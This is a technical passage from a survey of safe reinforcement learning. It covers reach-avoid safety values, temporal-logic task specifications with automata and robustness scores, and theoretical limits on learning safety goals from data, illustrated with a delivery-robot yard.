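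Ganai, Gong and colleagues found several weaknesses in this objective. If a robot will break a rule badly in ten steps, avoiding a smaller violation before then does not change the worst violation, so the learner gets no credit for it. The robot may also go on committing small violations indefinitely, even when it could return to safety. RCRL works only for policies and environments without randomness.

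RESPO, a method from Ganai, Gong and colleagues, minimizes the discounted sum of violations when safety is not possible. In a deterministic system, the best policy then returns to the safe set whenever some policy can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. For random systems, RESPO in effect returns to a probability criterion. It learns the probability of ever entering the unsafe region, using a recursion like those for reach-avoid probabilities, and weights reward by the chance that the safest policy stays safe. The researchers report few violations, and sometimes none, on simulated robots.

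Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine reward and safety in a single value. For a state $s$, action $a$ and disturbance $w$, it is

$$Q(s,a,w) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, m(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{ r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\min_{w'} Q(s',a',w')\big],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a,w) \Big\}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the current step, and $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the discounted safety value of the current policy. The safety value caps the expected reward. Where the cap applies, the policy can raise its score only by becoming safer. The designer has to scale the margin to match the rewards, since the equation compares them directly.

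The policy depends on $Q$, $Q$ depends on $Q_{\text{safe}}$, and $Q_{\text{safe}}$ depends on the policy. A small change in $Q$ can abruptly change the chosen action, so the combined update may not be a contraction. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value faster than the joint value and prove convergence for finite models.

Reported violations after training were near zero in tests with neural networks on continuous control tasks. When next states are random, however, the equation averages their safety values, so a positive value does not establish that every run is safe. For example, a 99% chance of a value of 1 and a 1% chance of −1 average to 0.98, which is positive despite the chance of an unsafe run.

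*Safe Score Matching* (2026) states that a policy that picks only actions with a safe worst-case value stays in the safe set forever, but that a learned approximation of this rule does not guarantee this.

Training for the worst case can also fail if the worst case is impossible to survive. In So and colleagues' example, an adversary picks a severe snowstorm and a high starting speed. Every policy crashes and gets the same score, so the learner gains nothing that would help it in milder weather. Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, learns which conditions some policy can survive while it trains the policy. It trains on conditions it has not yet solved and on previously solved ones where the current policy does badly.

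Without randomness, a safe run proves that a condition is survivable, but a crash may only reflect a poor policy, so the labels need care. For a simulated hopping robot, a third of the method's samples eventually went to a gap between two platforms, where the policy learned to stay safe. Across the simulated tasks, the method's policies covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method's policies did.

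### Standing still and unbounded noise

In the yard, only Long and Parked qualify, as they did under a cost limit of zero. The other two routes can enter the lane, and no gain in speed or reliability can make up for that.

However, the requirement does not rank Long above Parked. Maximizing the worst-case margin would even rank Parked higher if the depot is farther from the lane than the Long route's closest point. Supporters can reply that avoidance is a constraint and that the policies that satisfy it should be ranked by reward, which selects Long.

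Requiring every run to arrive as well would rule out standing still, but no route meets both requirements within 200 steps, because Long is late in 10% of runs. Long meets both only if the horizon is unlimited. Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stand still safely anyway and need a policy that keeps them moving.

Noise raises a more serious objection. A normally distributed disturbance can push the state out of the safe region whatever the controller does, as in Abate and colleagues' heating example. If each step adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m to the robot's position, a robot 2 m from the lane has a probability below $10^{-88}$ of landing in it, but the largest safe set is still empty, so the criterion can't distinguish this robot from one on the edge of the lane. Ganai, Gong and colleagues also call yes/no safe sets too conservative and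 impractical in random environments.

Designers usually respond by putting a bound on the disturbance. If the bound is five standard deviations, a normal error exceeds it with probability of about 0.00000057 per step. Over 100,000 deliveries of 200 steps, about 11 would include an error that the guarantee doesn't cover. Not all of these would end in the lane, but the designer has accepted a failure rate by choosing the bound. A wider bound makes such errors rarer but also shrinks the safe set.

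Ganai, Gao and Herbert also warn that planning for the worst disturbance can be excessively conservative. Requiring that no run ever leaves the safe region is easiest to defend when the disturbance has a physical limit, such as the top speed of a forklift.

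## Writing region goals in temporal logic

Practical instructions often combine several region goals in a certain order, such as "weigh the parcel, then take it to the dock, and never enter the forklift lane". A designer can write such an instruction in temporal logic as a formula built from names for regions and a few operators for time, without deciding how many points weighing the parcel is worth compared with a step into the forklift lane.

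Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give an example in which such points fail. An agent can choose between two routes. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal for certain. The second avoids all bad states with probability $1-p$, but otherwise gets stuck in one forever. If the aim is to arrive without touching a bad state, the second route is better for every $p$ below 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of $r$ per step in a bad state, the second route scores higher only if

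$$r\,(1 - 5p) > 0.8\,p.$$

For $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. For $p = 0.3$, no positive penalty works, because the stuck agent receives it at every step. Penalizing only the first bad step would help, but the penalty would still have to exceed 0.34 for $p = 0.3$ and 7.2 for $p = 0.9$. The same temporal logic formula specifies this task for every $p$.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

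Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite run. Its basic parts are yes/no statements about the current state, such as "dock", which is true when the robot is at the dock. Formulas combine these with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "implies" ($\rightarrow$), and with four operators for time:

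- **Next**, $\mathsf{X}\,p$: $p$ holds at the next step.
- **Always**, $\mathsf{G}\,p$: $p$ holds now and at every later step. "Always safe" is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lane}$.
- **Eventually**, $\mathsf{F}\,p$: $p$ holds now or at some later step. "Eventually at the target" is $\mathsf{F}\,\text{dock}$.
- **Until**, $p\ \mathsf{U}\ q$: $q$ holds at some step, and $p$ holds at every step before it. The reach-avoid goal is $\neg\text{lane}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{dock}$.

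Nesting the operators gives goals that none of them can express alone. If a robot starts in a contaminated zone, $\mathsf{F}\,\neg\text{zone}$ requires it to leave at least once, while $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{zone}$ requires it to leave for good. The order of the operators matters, since a robot that drives in and out of the zone forever satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\neg\text{zone}$, because it is repeatedly outside, but not $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{zone}$.

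Confusing reaching a goal with staying in it can distort experimental results. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, examined OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy that follows written instructions, on the task of putting two mugs on two plates. They repeated 47 runs that a standard benchmark had counted as successes and let the policy act for one more second after the first success. The goal held for the full second in only 16 of these runs. In one of the others, a mug touched its plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again.

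### The probability of satisfying a formula

The natural value of a policy is again a probability, here the probability that its runs satisfy the formula. In the table, a subscript on an operator limits the number of steps the operator covers.

| Formula | Shortcut | Edge | Long | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lane}$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lane}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
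| $\neg\text{lane}\ \mathsf{U}_{\le 200}\ \text{dock}$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| $\neg\text{lane}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{dock}$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

All four routes satisfy $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lane}$, because even the robot that tips over on Shortcut leaves the lane for good when the worker carries it away. The last two formulas differ only in the time limit, but Shortcut is the best route under the first and Long is the best under the second, because Long's probability of satisfying the formula rises from 0.90 to 1. Standard LTL has no deadlines, and a designer who omits a deadline accepts any delay.

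Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts probability thresholds inside the formula. The yard manager could require

$$\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.9}\big[\mathsf{F}_{\le 200}\,\text{dock}\big] \;\wedge\; \mathsf{P}_{\ge 1}\big[\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lane}\big],$$

which tolerates late parcels in up to 10% of runs but no entries into the lane. Only Long satisfies it.

For a given policy, a PCTL formula is true or false in each state, so one probability threshold can be nested inside another. The formula $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.9}[\mathsf{F}_{\le 50}\,\text{charger}]]$ requires at least a 99% chance that the robot visits only states from which it has at least a 90% chance of reaching a charger within 50 steps. However, PCTL requires a threshold for every temporal operator, so a designer cannot put "eventually always" under a single threshold. PCTL also does not rank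 the policies that satisfy a formula.

### From a formula to an automaton

A policy based only on the robot's position cannot complete "weigh, then deliver", because at a junction between the two places the correct turn depends on whether the robot has already weighed the parcel. The usual remedy is to translate the formula into an automaton, a finite memory that updates at each step according to which regions the robot is in.

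Let $A$ be the weighing station, $B$ the dock and $U$ the lane, with no overlap between them. "Visit $A$, then $B$, never $U$" is the formula

$$\mathsf{F}(A \wedge \mathsf{F}\,B) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg U.$$

Its automaton has four states and starts in $q_0$. The last four columns give the next state, depending on where the robot is.

| State | Meaning | In $A$ | In $B$ | In $U$ | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
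| $q_0$ | $A$ not yet visited | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_3$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | $A$ visited, $B$ still to come | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$ | $A$ and then $B$ visited | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_3$ | $U$ entered | $q_3$ | $q_3$ | $q_3$ | $q_3$ |

If the robot goes from the depot through the junction to the weighing station, then back through the junction to the dock, the automaton passes through $q_0, q_0, q_1, q_1, q_2$. If the robot goes to the dock and then to the station, the automaton ends in $q_1$, and the robot still has to return to the dock.

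The product of the MDP and the automaton has pairs $(s, q)$ as its states. Writing $\delta(q, s')$ for the table's entry when the robot is at $s'$, its transition probabilities are

$$P\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, s'), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A yard with 1,000 states gives a product with at most 4,000. The junction now appears as several states, so a policy that depends only on the current pair can turn towards the station in $q_0$ and towards the dock in $q_1$.

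The formula is now a region goal in the product. Because "never $U$" also applies after the delivery, a run satisfies the formula exactly when it enters $q_2$ and stays there. Here this is equivalent to visiting $q_2$ infinitely often, which is the acceptance condition of a Büchi automaton. If the lane matters only until the delivery, the formula is $\neg U\ \mathsf{U}\ (A \wedge (\neg U\ \mathsf{U}\ B))$ and the run can stop at $q_2$. The probability of satisfying this formula is an ordinary reach-avoid probability, with $q_2$ as the target and $q_3$ as the unsafe region.

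"Eventually always" needs an additional mechanism because an observer can't tell during a run whether the robot's latest departure from the zone is its last. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes automata that leave this guess to the policy. The policy gets an extra action, which amounts to declaring that it has left for good. It must take this action to succeed, but any later return to the zone means failure.

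Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* that in the worst case, the size of the translated automaton grows doubly exponentially with the number of basic statements. Some goals can't be represented by any finite automaton. For example, doing one job any number of times and then a second job exactly as often would require a memory that can count without limit.

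### How well a run satisfies a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends margin functions from single regions to whole formulas. Its basic statements have the form $f(s) \ge 0$, where $f$ is a margin, and its temporal operators carry time limits. The robustness score $\rho$ of a run follows the structure of the formula:

$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2) = \min\{\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2)\},$$

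$$\rho(\mathsf{G}\,\varphi) = \min_t \rho_t(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\mathsf{F}\,\varphi) = \max_t \rho_t(\varphi),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the score from step $t$ onwards. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula and a negative score means that it does not. For "until", the score combines minima and maxima in the same way as the reach-avoid score of Hsu and colleagues.

The score can show when a success rate depends on an arbitrary threshold. In another of Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tasks, a robot had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. One run passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although both left the pudding slightly inside the basket. A third run put a juice carton in the basket instead and failed by 448.5 mm. The success rate counts the two failed runs equally. On the mug task, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 45 of 50 runs, but all five failures were within 4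 mm of the threshold and left both mugs on their plates.

Robustness also has weaknesses as a training signal. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) points out that a condition such as "the light is on" has no natural margin. If its value is 1 when the light is on and −1 otherwise, a robot that narrowly misses the switch scores the same as one that moves away from it. When a formula combines distances with forces, the minimum compares metres with newtons, so the designer has to choose a scale. This brings back the weights that the formula was meant to avoid.

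Averaging the score over runs can also rank a policy that sometimes enters the lane above one that never does. A policy that stays 5 metres from the lane in 90% of runs and drives 0.5 metres into it in the other 10% has an average robustness of 4.45 metres, while a policy that always stays 1 metre away averages 1 metre.

### Reward machines and geometric LTL

A learner rewarded only for satisfying a long formula may wait many steps for any reward. A reward machine addresses this by keeping the automaton's memory but attaching rewards to its transitions. The policy then maximizes expected discounted reward instead of the probability of satisfaction.

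In the weighing task, with a reward of 1 for moving from $q_1$ to $q_2$, the expected return is the probability of delivering without first entering the lane, except that discounting favours faster deliveries. Partial rewards speed up learning but can change the goal. If weighing and delivery each earn 0.5, then before discounting, a policy that always weighs the parcel and never delivers it scores 0.5, while one that completes the task in 40% of runs and otherwise stays at the depot scores 0.4.

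Reward machines cannot express every LTL goal, but Subramani and colleagues proved that they can express tasks that LTL cannot. An LTL formula gives every run a score of 0 or 1, so it cannot express that one outcome is worth half as much as another.

Littman and colleagues propose geometric LTL (GLTL), which gives each temporal operator a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Always out of the lane" means staying out until the operator expires, and "eventually at the dock" means arriving before it does. For the agent with two routes, the second route is more likely to satisfy the GLTL version of "no bad state until the goal" for every $p$ below 1, because the first route always fails.

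The expiry makes a policy's value change smoothly. For the robot that enters the lane with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the value of the LTL formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{lane}$ jumps from 0 to 1 when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0, and no finite number of trials can reliably tell the two cases apart. If the operator expires with probability 0.01 per step, the value is instead

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,\varepsilon},$$

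which is 0.990 for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 0.910 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. A small error in estimating $\varepsilon$ now causes only a small error in the value.

But the new "always" is weaker than the old one. A policy that is certain to enter the lane after 1,000 safe steps has a value of about 0.99996, because the operator has almost certainly expired by then. This policy ranks above the one that enters with probability 0.0001 per step. The random deadline, like the horizon set by a discount factor, has to be long enough for the task.

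### Policies that follow new formulas

Recent experiments mostly train one policy to satisfy many formulas, including some absent from training. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) compares five such methods. In one set of tasks, a simulated robot had to visit coloured zones in a given order while avoiding others. The table shows success rates on formulas like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. The last column shows the share of runs that entered a forbidden zone in tasks that require the robot to keep revisiting two zones and never enter two others.

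| Method | Success, familiar formulas | Success, unfamiliar formulas | Violations, repeated visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 46% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | not tested |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 34% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 4% |

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduced GenZ-LTL, which comes from the same group that built this benchmark. GenZ-LTL splits the automaton's path to success into reach-avoid subgoals and gives the policy only the current one, so a long formula takes the policy's input no further from what it saw in training than a short one does. It also uses a learned Hamilton–Jacobi value to treat the regions to avoid as a worst-case constraint, while the other methods have no explicit safety constraint in training. This constraint probably explains much of its advantage on the repeated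 tasks, where every extra step is another chance to enter a forbidden zone.

Working on one subgoal at a time can be short-sighted. Abate and colleagues give an example in which a robot must pick up a parcel and then the tool its task specifies, either a hammer or a wrench. Two rooms have parcels, but each has only one of the tools, and the robot cannot go back once it has chosen a room. A policy given only the parcel subgoal chooses the correct room half the time. Their method, SemLTL, gives the policy a description of the whole remaining task, and this policy learned to choose the correct room.

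SemLTL also builds the automaton's states only as the robot needs them. For the largest family of tasks, the full automata had 1,162 states on average, but SemLTL built about seven states per run and succeeded in 79% of runs. On the same tasks, DeepLTL could not choose its first action within ten minutes. Across the families of finite tasks, SemLTL's success rate ranged from 79% to 100%.

Brozovich and colleagues train a network to predict from the run so far whether it will satisfy the goal, and give the network's internal features to the policy as memory, so they don't need to build an automaton. They prove that this memory is sufficient if the predictions are accurate enough and different automaton states lead to different chances of success. On the task of doing two jobs equally often, four of five training runs learned to do each job nine times, and the fifth learned to do each only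 once. An automaton-based method, which needed 137 states to count up to 15, learned to do each job twice. On a simulated four-legged robot, the predictor learned more slowly than the other methods, which had the automaton from the start, but eventually earned 25% more reward than the best of them.

Zoellner and colleagues train their robot without using the formula. The robot learns movements from demonstrations, and a second network predicts which condition each proposed movement will bring about next, such as an open drawer. The robot then uses the automaton to select the movement that makes the most progress toward satisfying the formula. The average success rate was 94.3% on six composite tasks in a simulated kitchen-like setting with a drawer, a door and a switch. A physical arm also poured from a box into two bowls alternately, three times over, in all five trials. Because the method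 looks only one event ahead, the robot may fail to satisfy a formula that some policy could satisfy.

These success rates show that policies can often follow formulas that were not in their training. The rates are too low for a manager who allows only one failure in a thousand, and most of them come from simulations in which the computer can determine exactly which conditions hold.

### Formulas that say the wrong thing

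An LTL formula may not mean what its author intended. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk on robot planning, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, they tested students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Both groups misread formulas, but the most common source of errors was translating English into LTL, which is what a designer has to do.

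Checking someone else's formula is also hard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether given sets of STL constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, 45% of their answers were correct. They tended to approve the constraints, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on faulty ones. This bias is dangerous in a safety review because it can lead reviewers to approve faulty constraints.

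Language models can write a first draft of a formula, but they also make mistakes. *ReasonSTL* (2026) presents a model trained to translate natural language into temporal logic, and even this model can misplace an implication in a nested formula. In the yard, "whenever a forklift is coming, the robot eventually leaves the lane" is $\mathsf{G}(\text{forklift} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\neg\text{lane})$. Moving the implication outside "always" gives $(\mathsf{G}\,\text{forklift}) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\neg\text{lane}$, which is true if there is at least one moment without a forklift, so the robot could stay in the lane forever. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) also warns that such translations need careful human supervision, and calls it an important open problem to check efficiently that a set of requirements is consistent.

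Supporters of logic can reply that penalties are also easy to get wrong, as the route with the stuck agent shows, and that a formula at least has an exact meaning, so a designer can check which example runs it accepts. This is a good reason to test formulas on examples, including bad runs they should reject, but it doesn't justify trusting a reviewer who has only read the formulas.

### All or nothing

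Another objection is that a run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so one step in the lane counts as much as 100. Robustness distinguishes two such runs only if the robot goes deeper into the lane in one of them, because the score depends on the worst moment, not on how long the robot stays there.

A designer can write a formula that permits brief lapses. The requirement $\mathsf{G}(\text{lane} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\neg\text{lane})$ allows a visit to the lane only if it lasts a single step. Edge satisfies it in every run and Shortcut in 99% of runs. If the manager also requires arrival within 200 steps, Edge becomes the best of the four routes, satisfying both requirements with probability 1.

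Mensah and Kress-Gazit revised a formula in this way for a robot that turns on a stove. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 49 successful runs, 42 broke the original limit of 140 newtons on contact forces, mostly because the force rose briefly as a finger pressed the button. They then allowed forces of up to 280 newtons, provided that any force above 140 fell below it again within half a second. Fifteen of the runs broke the new rule, nearly all with long presses. The designer still has to choose such limits, but can set them in newtons and seconds instead of points of reward.

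## Whether a learner can know from data that the goal will be met

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner has to work from a finite number of observed steps, but a goal such as "never enter the lane" covers infinitely many steps. A trained policy may well meet such a goal, but researchers have proved that no algorithm can guarantee that it does in every environment without knowledge that the data do not contain.

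### The PAC guarantee

The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The learner tries actions in the real system or a simulator, observes the next states, and can return to the start whenever it likes. After $N$ observed steps it outputs a policy $\pi$. Let $V^\pi$ be the probability that this policy meets the goal, and let $V^*$ be the best achievable probability. A PAC algorithm guarantees

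$$\Pr\big(V^\pi \ge V^* - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for any positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ that the designer picks. The outer probability refers to the luck of the learner in what it observes. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, each training run has at least a 99% chance of producing a policy within five percentage points of the best.

The number $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the goal, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them and so could not tell when to stop.

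Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is met. "Stay out of the lane for 200 steps" meets this condition. "Always stay out of the lane", "eventually reach the dock" and the reach-avoid goal without a deadline do not. Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid that must reach a flag without stepping on water. This goal is PAC-learnable with a limit of 15 steps, but not without a limit.

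### Two worlds that look alike

The proof uses a pair of environments that a learner cannot tell apart soon enough. In a yard version, the robot starts in a state $g$ with two actions, and its goal is to reach the dock eventually. In world A, action 1 takes it to the dock with probability $p$, and action 2 drops it into a pit with probability $p$. Otherwise the robot stays in $g$. World B swaps the two actions. In either world, repeating the right action reaches the dock with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one never does.

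Both worlds produce the same observations until the robot first leaves $g$. A policy that succeeds with probability $x$ in world A succeeds with probability $1-x$ in world B, so no policy is near-optimal in both when $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Therefore, in at least one of the two worlds, a learner that has seen no exit has at most an even chance of choosing a near-optimal policy.

The chance of seeing an exit in $N$ tries is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 tries reveal an exit with a probability of only 9.5%. Even if one exit always led the learner to the right policy, its chance of success in the less favourable world would be at most 0.095 + 0.905 × 0.5, or about 55%. From this argument, Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

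$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the learner needs about 2,300 steps if $p$ is 1 in 1,000, and 23,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. Any $N$ the designer fixes in advance will be too small if $p$ is small enough.

The argument extends to every goal whose outcome cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Each such goal has a loop that a run can repeat any number of times and still either succeed or fail afterwards. For "always stay out of the lane", the loop is a safe step. If this loop is placed at $g$, with one exit leading to success and the other to failure, then meeting the goal means choosing the right action at $g$.

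Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm. On the two-world example, they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and gave the learners between 10 and 100,000 steps. They estimated how often each learner's policy came within 0.1 of the best success probability. For every $p$, this frequency eventually rose towards 1, but smaller $p$ required more steps. Experiments in a gridworld with traps led to the same conclusion. The experiments show that the problem affects existing algorithms, and the theorem implies that no better algorithm could avoid it.

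Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety goals. They explain this result by the jump described earlier. Any positive chance per step of entering the lane makes failure certain over an unlimited horizon, so a tiny change in the model can reverse the best choice. Their proof gives one unlearnable safety goal, whereas the theorem of Yang and colleagues covers every LTL goal without a fixed horizon.

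### Why discounted reward escapes the theorem

Algorithms with PAC guarantees have long existed for discounted reward, even over an unlimited horizon. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, explain this through uniform continuity. A way of scoring runs is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The learner can then ignore everything after step $H$ and solve a finite problem.

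If the only reward is 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.99, an arrival after step 459 is worth less than 0.01, so the first 459 steps determine the score to within 0.01. The same theorem covers reward machines with discounting and geometric LTL, whose operators expire at random.

The price is that the guarantee applies to the discounted score, which may say little about the original goal. In the two-world example with $p$ = 1 in 10,000, always taking the right action has a discounted value of

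$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098.$$

The policy that always takes the wrong action has a value of 0. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a learner that outputs this policy still meets its guarantee, even though the robot never reaches the dock.

Choosing a better reward cannot remove this problem in general. Alur and colleagues describe a set of states and actions for which every discounted reward favours the wrong policy under some transition probabilities, because discounting undervalues paths that take many steps. A discount factor close enough to 1 would fix any particular case, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

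Yang shows the practical difficulty on the slippery grid, where the robot wades through the water if the penalty is too small and never leaves its starting tile if the penalty is too large. The range of penalties that work changes when the discount factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

### Setting a deadline

The simplest response to the theorem is to judge the goal over a finite horizon. This works because a hazard rare enough for the learner to miss is unlikely to cause failure within a fixed number of steps. For example, a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step causes failure in only about 2% of 200-step runs, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the learner can miss it and still produce a near-optimal policy. Over an unlimited horizon, the same hazard makes failure certain.

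For the proof, Yang and colleagues add an automaton's memory to the state, give a reward of 1 for success, and apply an existing algorithm for finite horizons. Its worst-case bound on the number of observed steps grows in proportion to

$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{|S|^2|A|H^4}{\varepsilon},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a yard with 1,000 states, five actions, 200 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about $10^{17}$, before constants, logarithms and the extra memory. Practical learners may need far fewer steps, but a goal can be PAC-learnable and still be out of reach for a guarantee of this kind.

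Someone who knows how long success takes can also derive a deadline instead of imposing one. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the expected conditional distance $L$, the average number of steps to the target in runs that reach it. Cutting the horizon to $2(L+1)/\varepsilon$ lowers the success probability by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, a horizon of 4,040 steps is enough for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) similarly relies on a recurrence time, which measures how soon finite runs show the long-term behaviour of infinite ones. Neither $L$ nor the recurrence time is normally known before learning.

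### Assuming a smallest transition probability

Another reply is to keep the unlimited horizon but assume that every possible transition has at least some known probability $p_{\min}$. Repeatedly trying an action without leaving a set of states is then evidence that the action cannot lead out of it. If it could, the chance of not seeing an exit in $n$ tries would be at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, 688 tries without an exit reduce that chance to 0.1%. With $p_{\min} = 0.0001$, the same reduction takes about 69,000 tries. Once the learner has tried each relevant action that often without an exit, it can treat the set as closed and obtain a PAC guarantee for a goal without a deadline.

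Nobody knows $p_{\min}$ for a real yard, so *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) has the learner guess it. In stage $k$, the algorithm assumes $p_{\min}$ is at least $1/2^k$ and sets both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to $1/2^k$. Eventually the guess falls below the true value, and $\varepsilon$ falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal is exactly optimal. The failure probabilities of these later stages have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages produce a suboptimal policy.

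The learner therefore eventually produces only optimal policies, but it cannot tell when it has started doing so. The general lower bound on the gap between policies is too small to help in practice. For ten states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, it is about $10^{-58}$.

Tests on nine standard benchmarks show that a learner can find an excellent policy long before it can prove that the policy is excellent. Policy quality settled at a median of stage 2. In one benchmark, where several processes compete for shared resources, the learner's upper and lower bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16.

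### Knowing what can happen

A designer may know which next states are possible without knowing how likely they are. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the states from which some policy can succeed with probability one depend only on which transitions are possible. A computer that is given these transitions can find those states without data. In the two-world example, a learner that knows which action can lead to the dock and which to the pit solves the problem before its first try.

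Knowing which transitions are possible helps less when the best success probability is below 1. Suppose one action reaches the dock with probability $2p$ and the pit with probability $p$, while the other does the reverse. The first action succeeds in two thirds of runs and the second in one third. Both actions have the same list of possible transitions, so the learner again has to wait for exits that may be arbitrarily rare.

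### Accepting an interval

A learner can also report the value of $\varepsilon$ that its data support. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm that runs for a set time, then returns a policy and a value of $\varepsilon$ for it. This value may be 1, which is uninformative.

Palasamudram and colleagues' method of bounds shows how this happens. The learner makes a cautious estimate of each transition probability, then counts the remaining probability as failure for the lower bound and as success for the upper bound. If the robot has tried each action 1,000 times at $g$ and never left, then with 99% confidence per estimate, each action keeps it there with a probability of at least 0.949. The other 0.051 could lead anywhere. With no deadline, a robot that leaves with this probability at each step will eventually do so, and the interval for the best success probability therefore runs from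 0 to 1. A million tries of each action would not change the interval. With a deadline of 200 steps, however, a million tries would reduce the upper bound to 0.28.

An interval that reflects the real uncertainty is better than a false guarantee, and for many systems it will be narrow enough to use. But the manager can't be sure in advance that training will produce a useful answer.

### Staying safe while learning

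A PAC guarantee covers the policy at the end of training. To reach that policy, the learner may try every action many times, including driving into the lane. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a yard with forklifts the robot has to be safe from its first step.

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, compare safe exploration to Philippe Petit's preparation for his 1974 tightrope walk between two skyscrapers. Petit could not learn by falling from that height, but he could practise on a similar wire a few feet above the ground. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), explores safe actions that provide information about risky ones.

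Their definition of safety requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner never takes a dangerous action during an infinitely long run. A small constant risk at each step would not satisfy this, because the risk builds up over the run. The learner must also perform nearly as well as the best policy that stays within a certain safe set, on all but a limited number of steps.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

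- The learner knows which actions are immediately dangerous. It still has to discover which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later.
- It starts with a set of safe state-action pairs. It can stay within this set for ever and travel between any two of its states.
- For any two state-action pairs, it has a bound on how much their effects differ, once it has matched each next state of one with a next state of the other. For the two tightropes, the matching pairs the same position on each rope, and the difference is zero.
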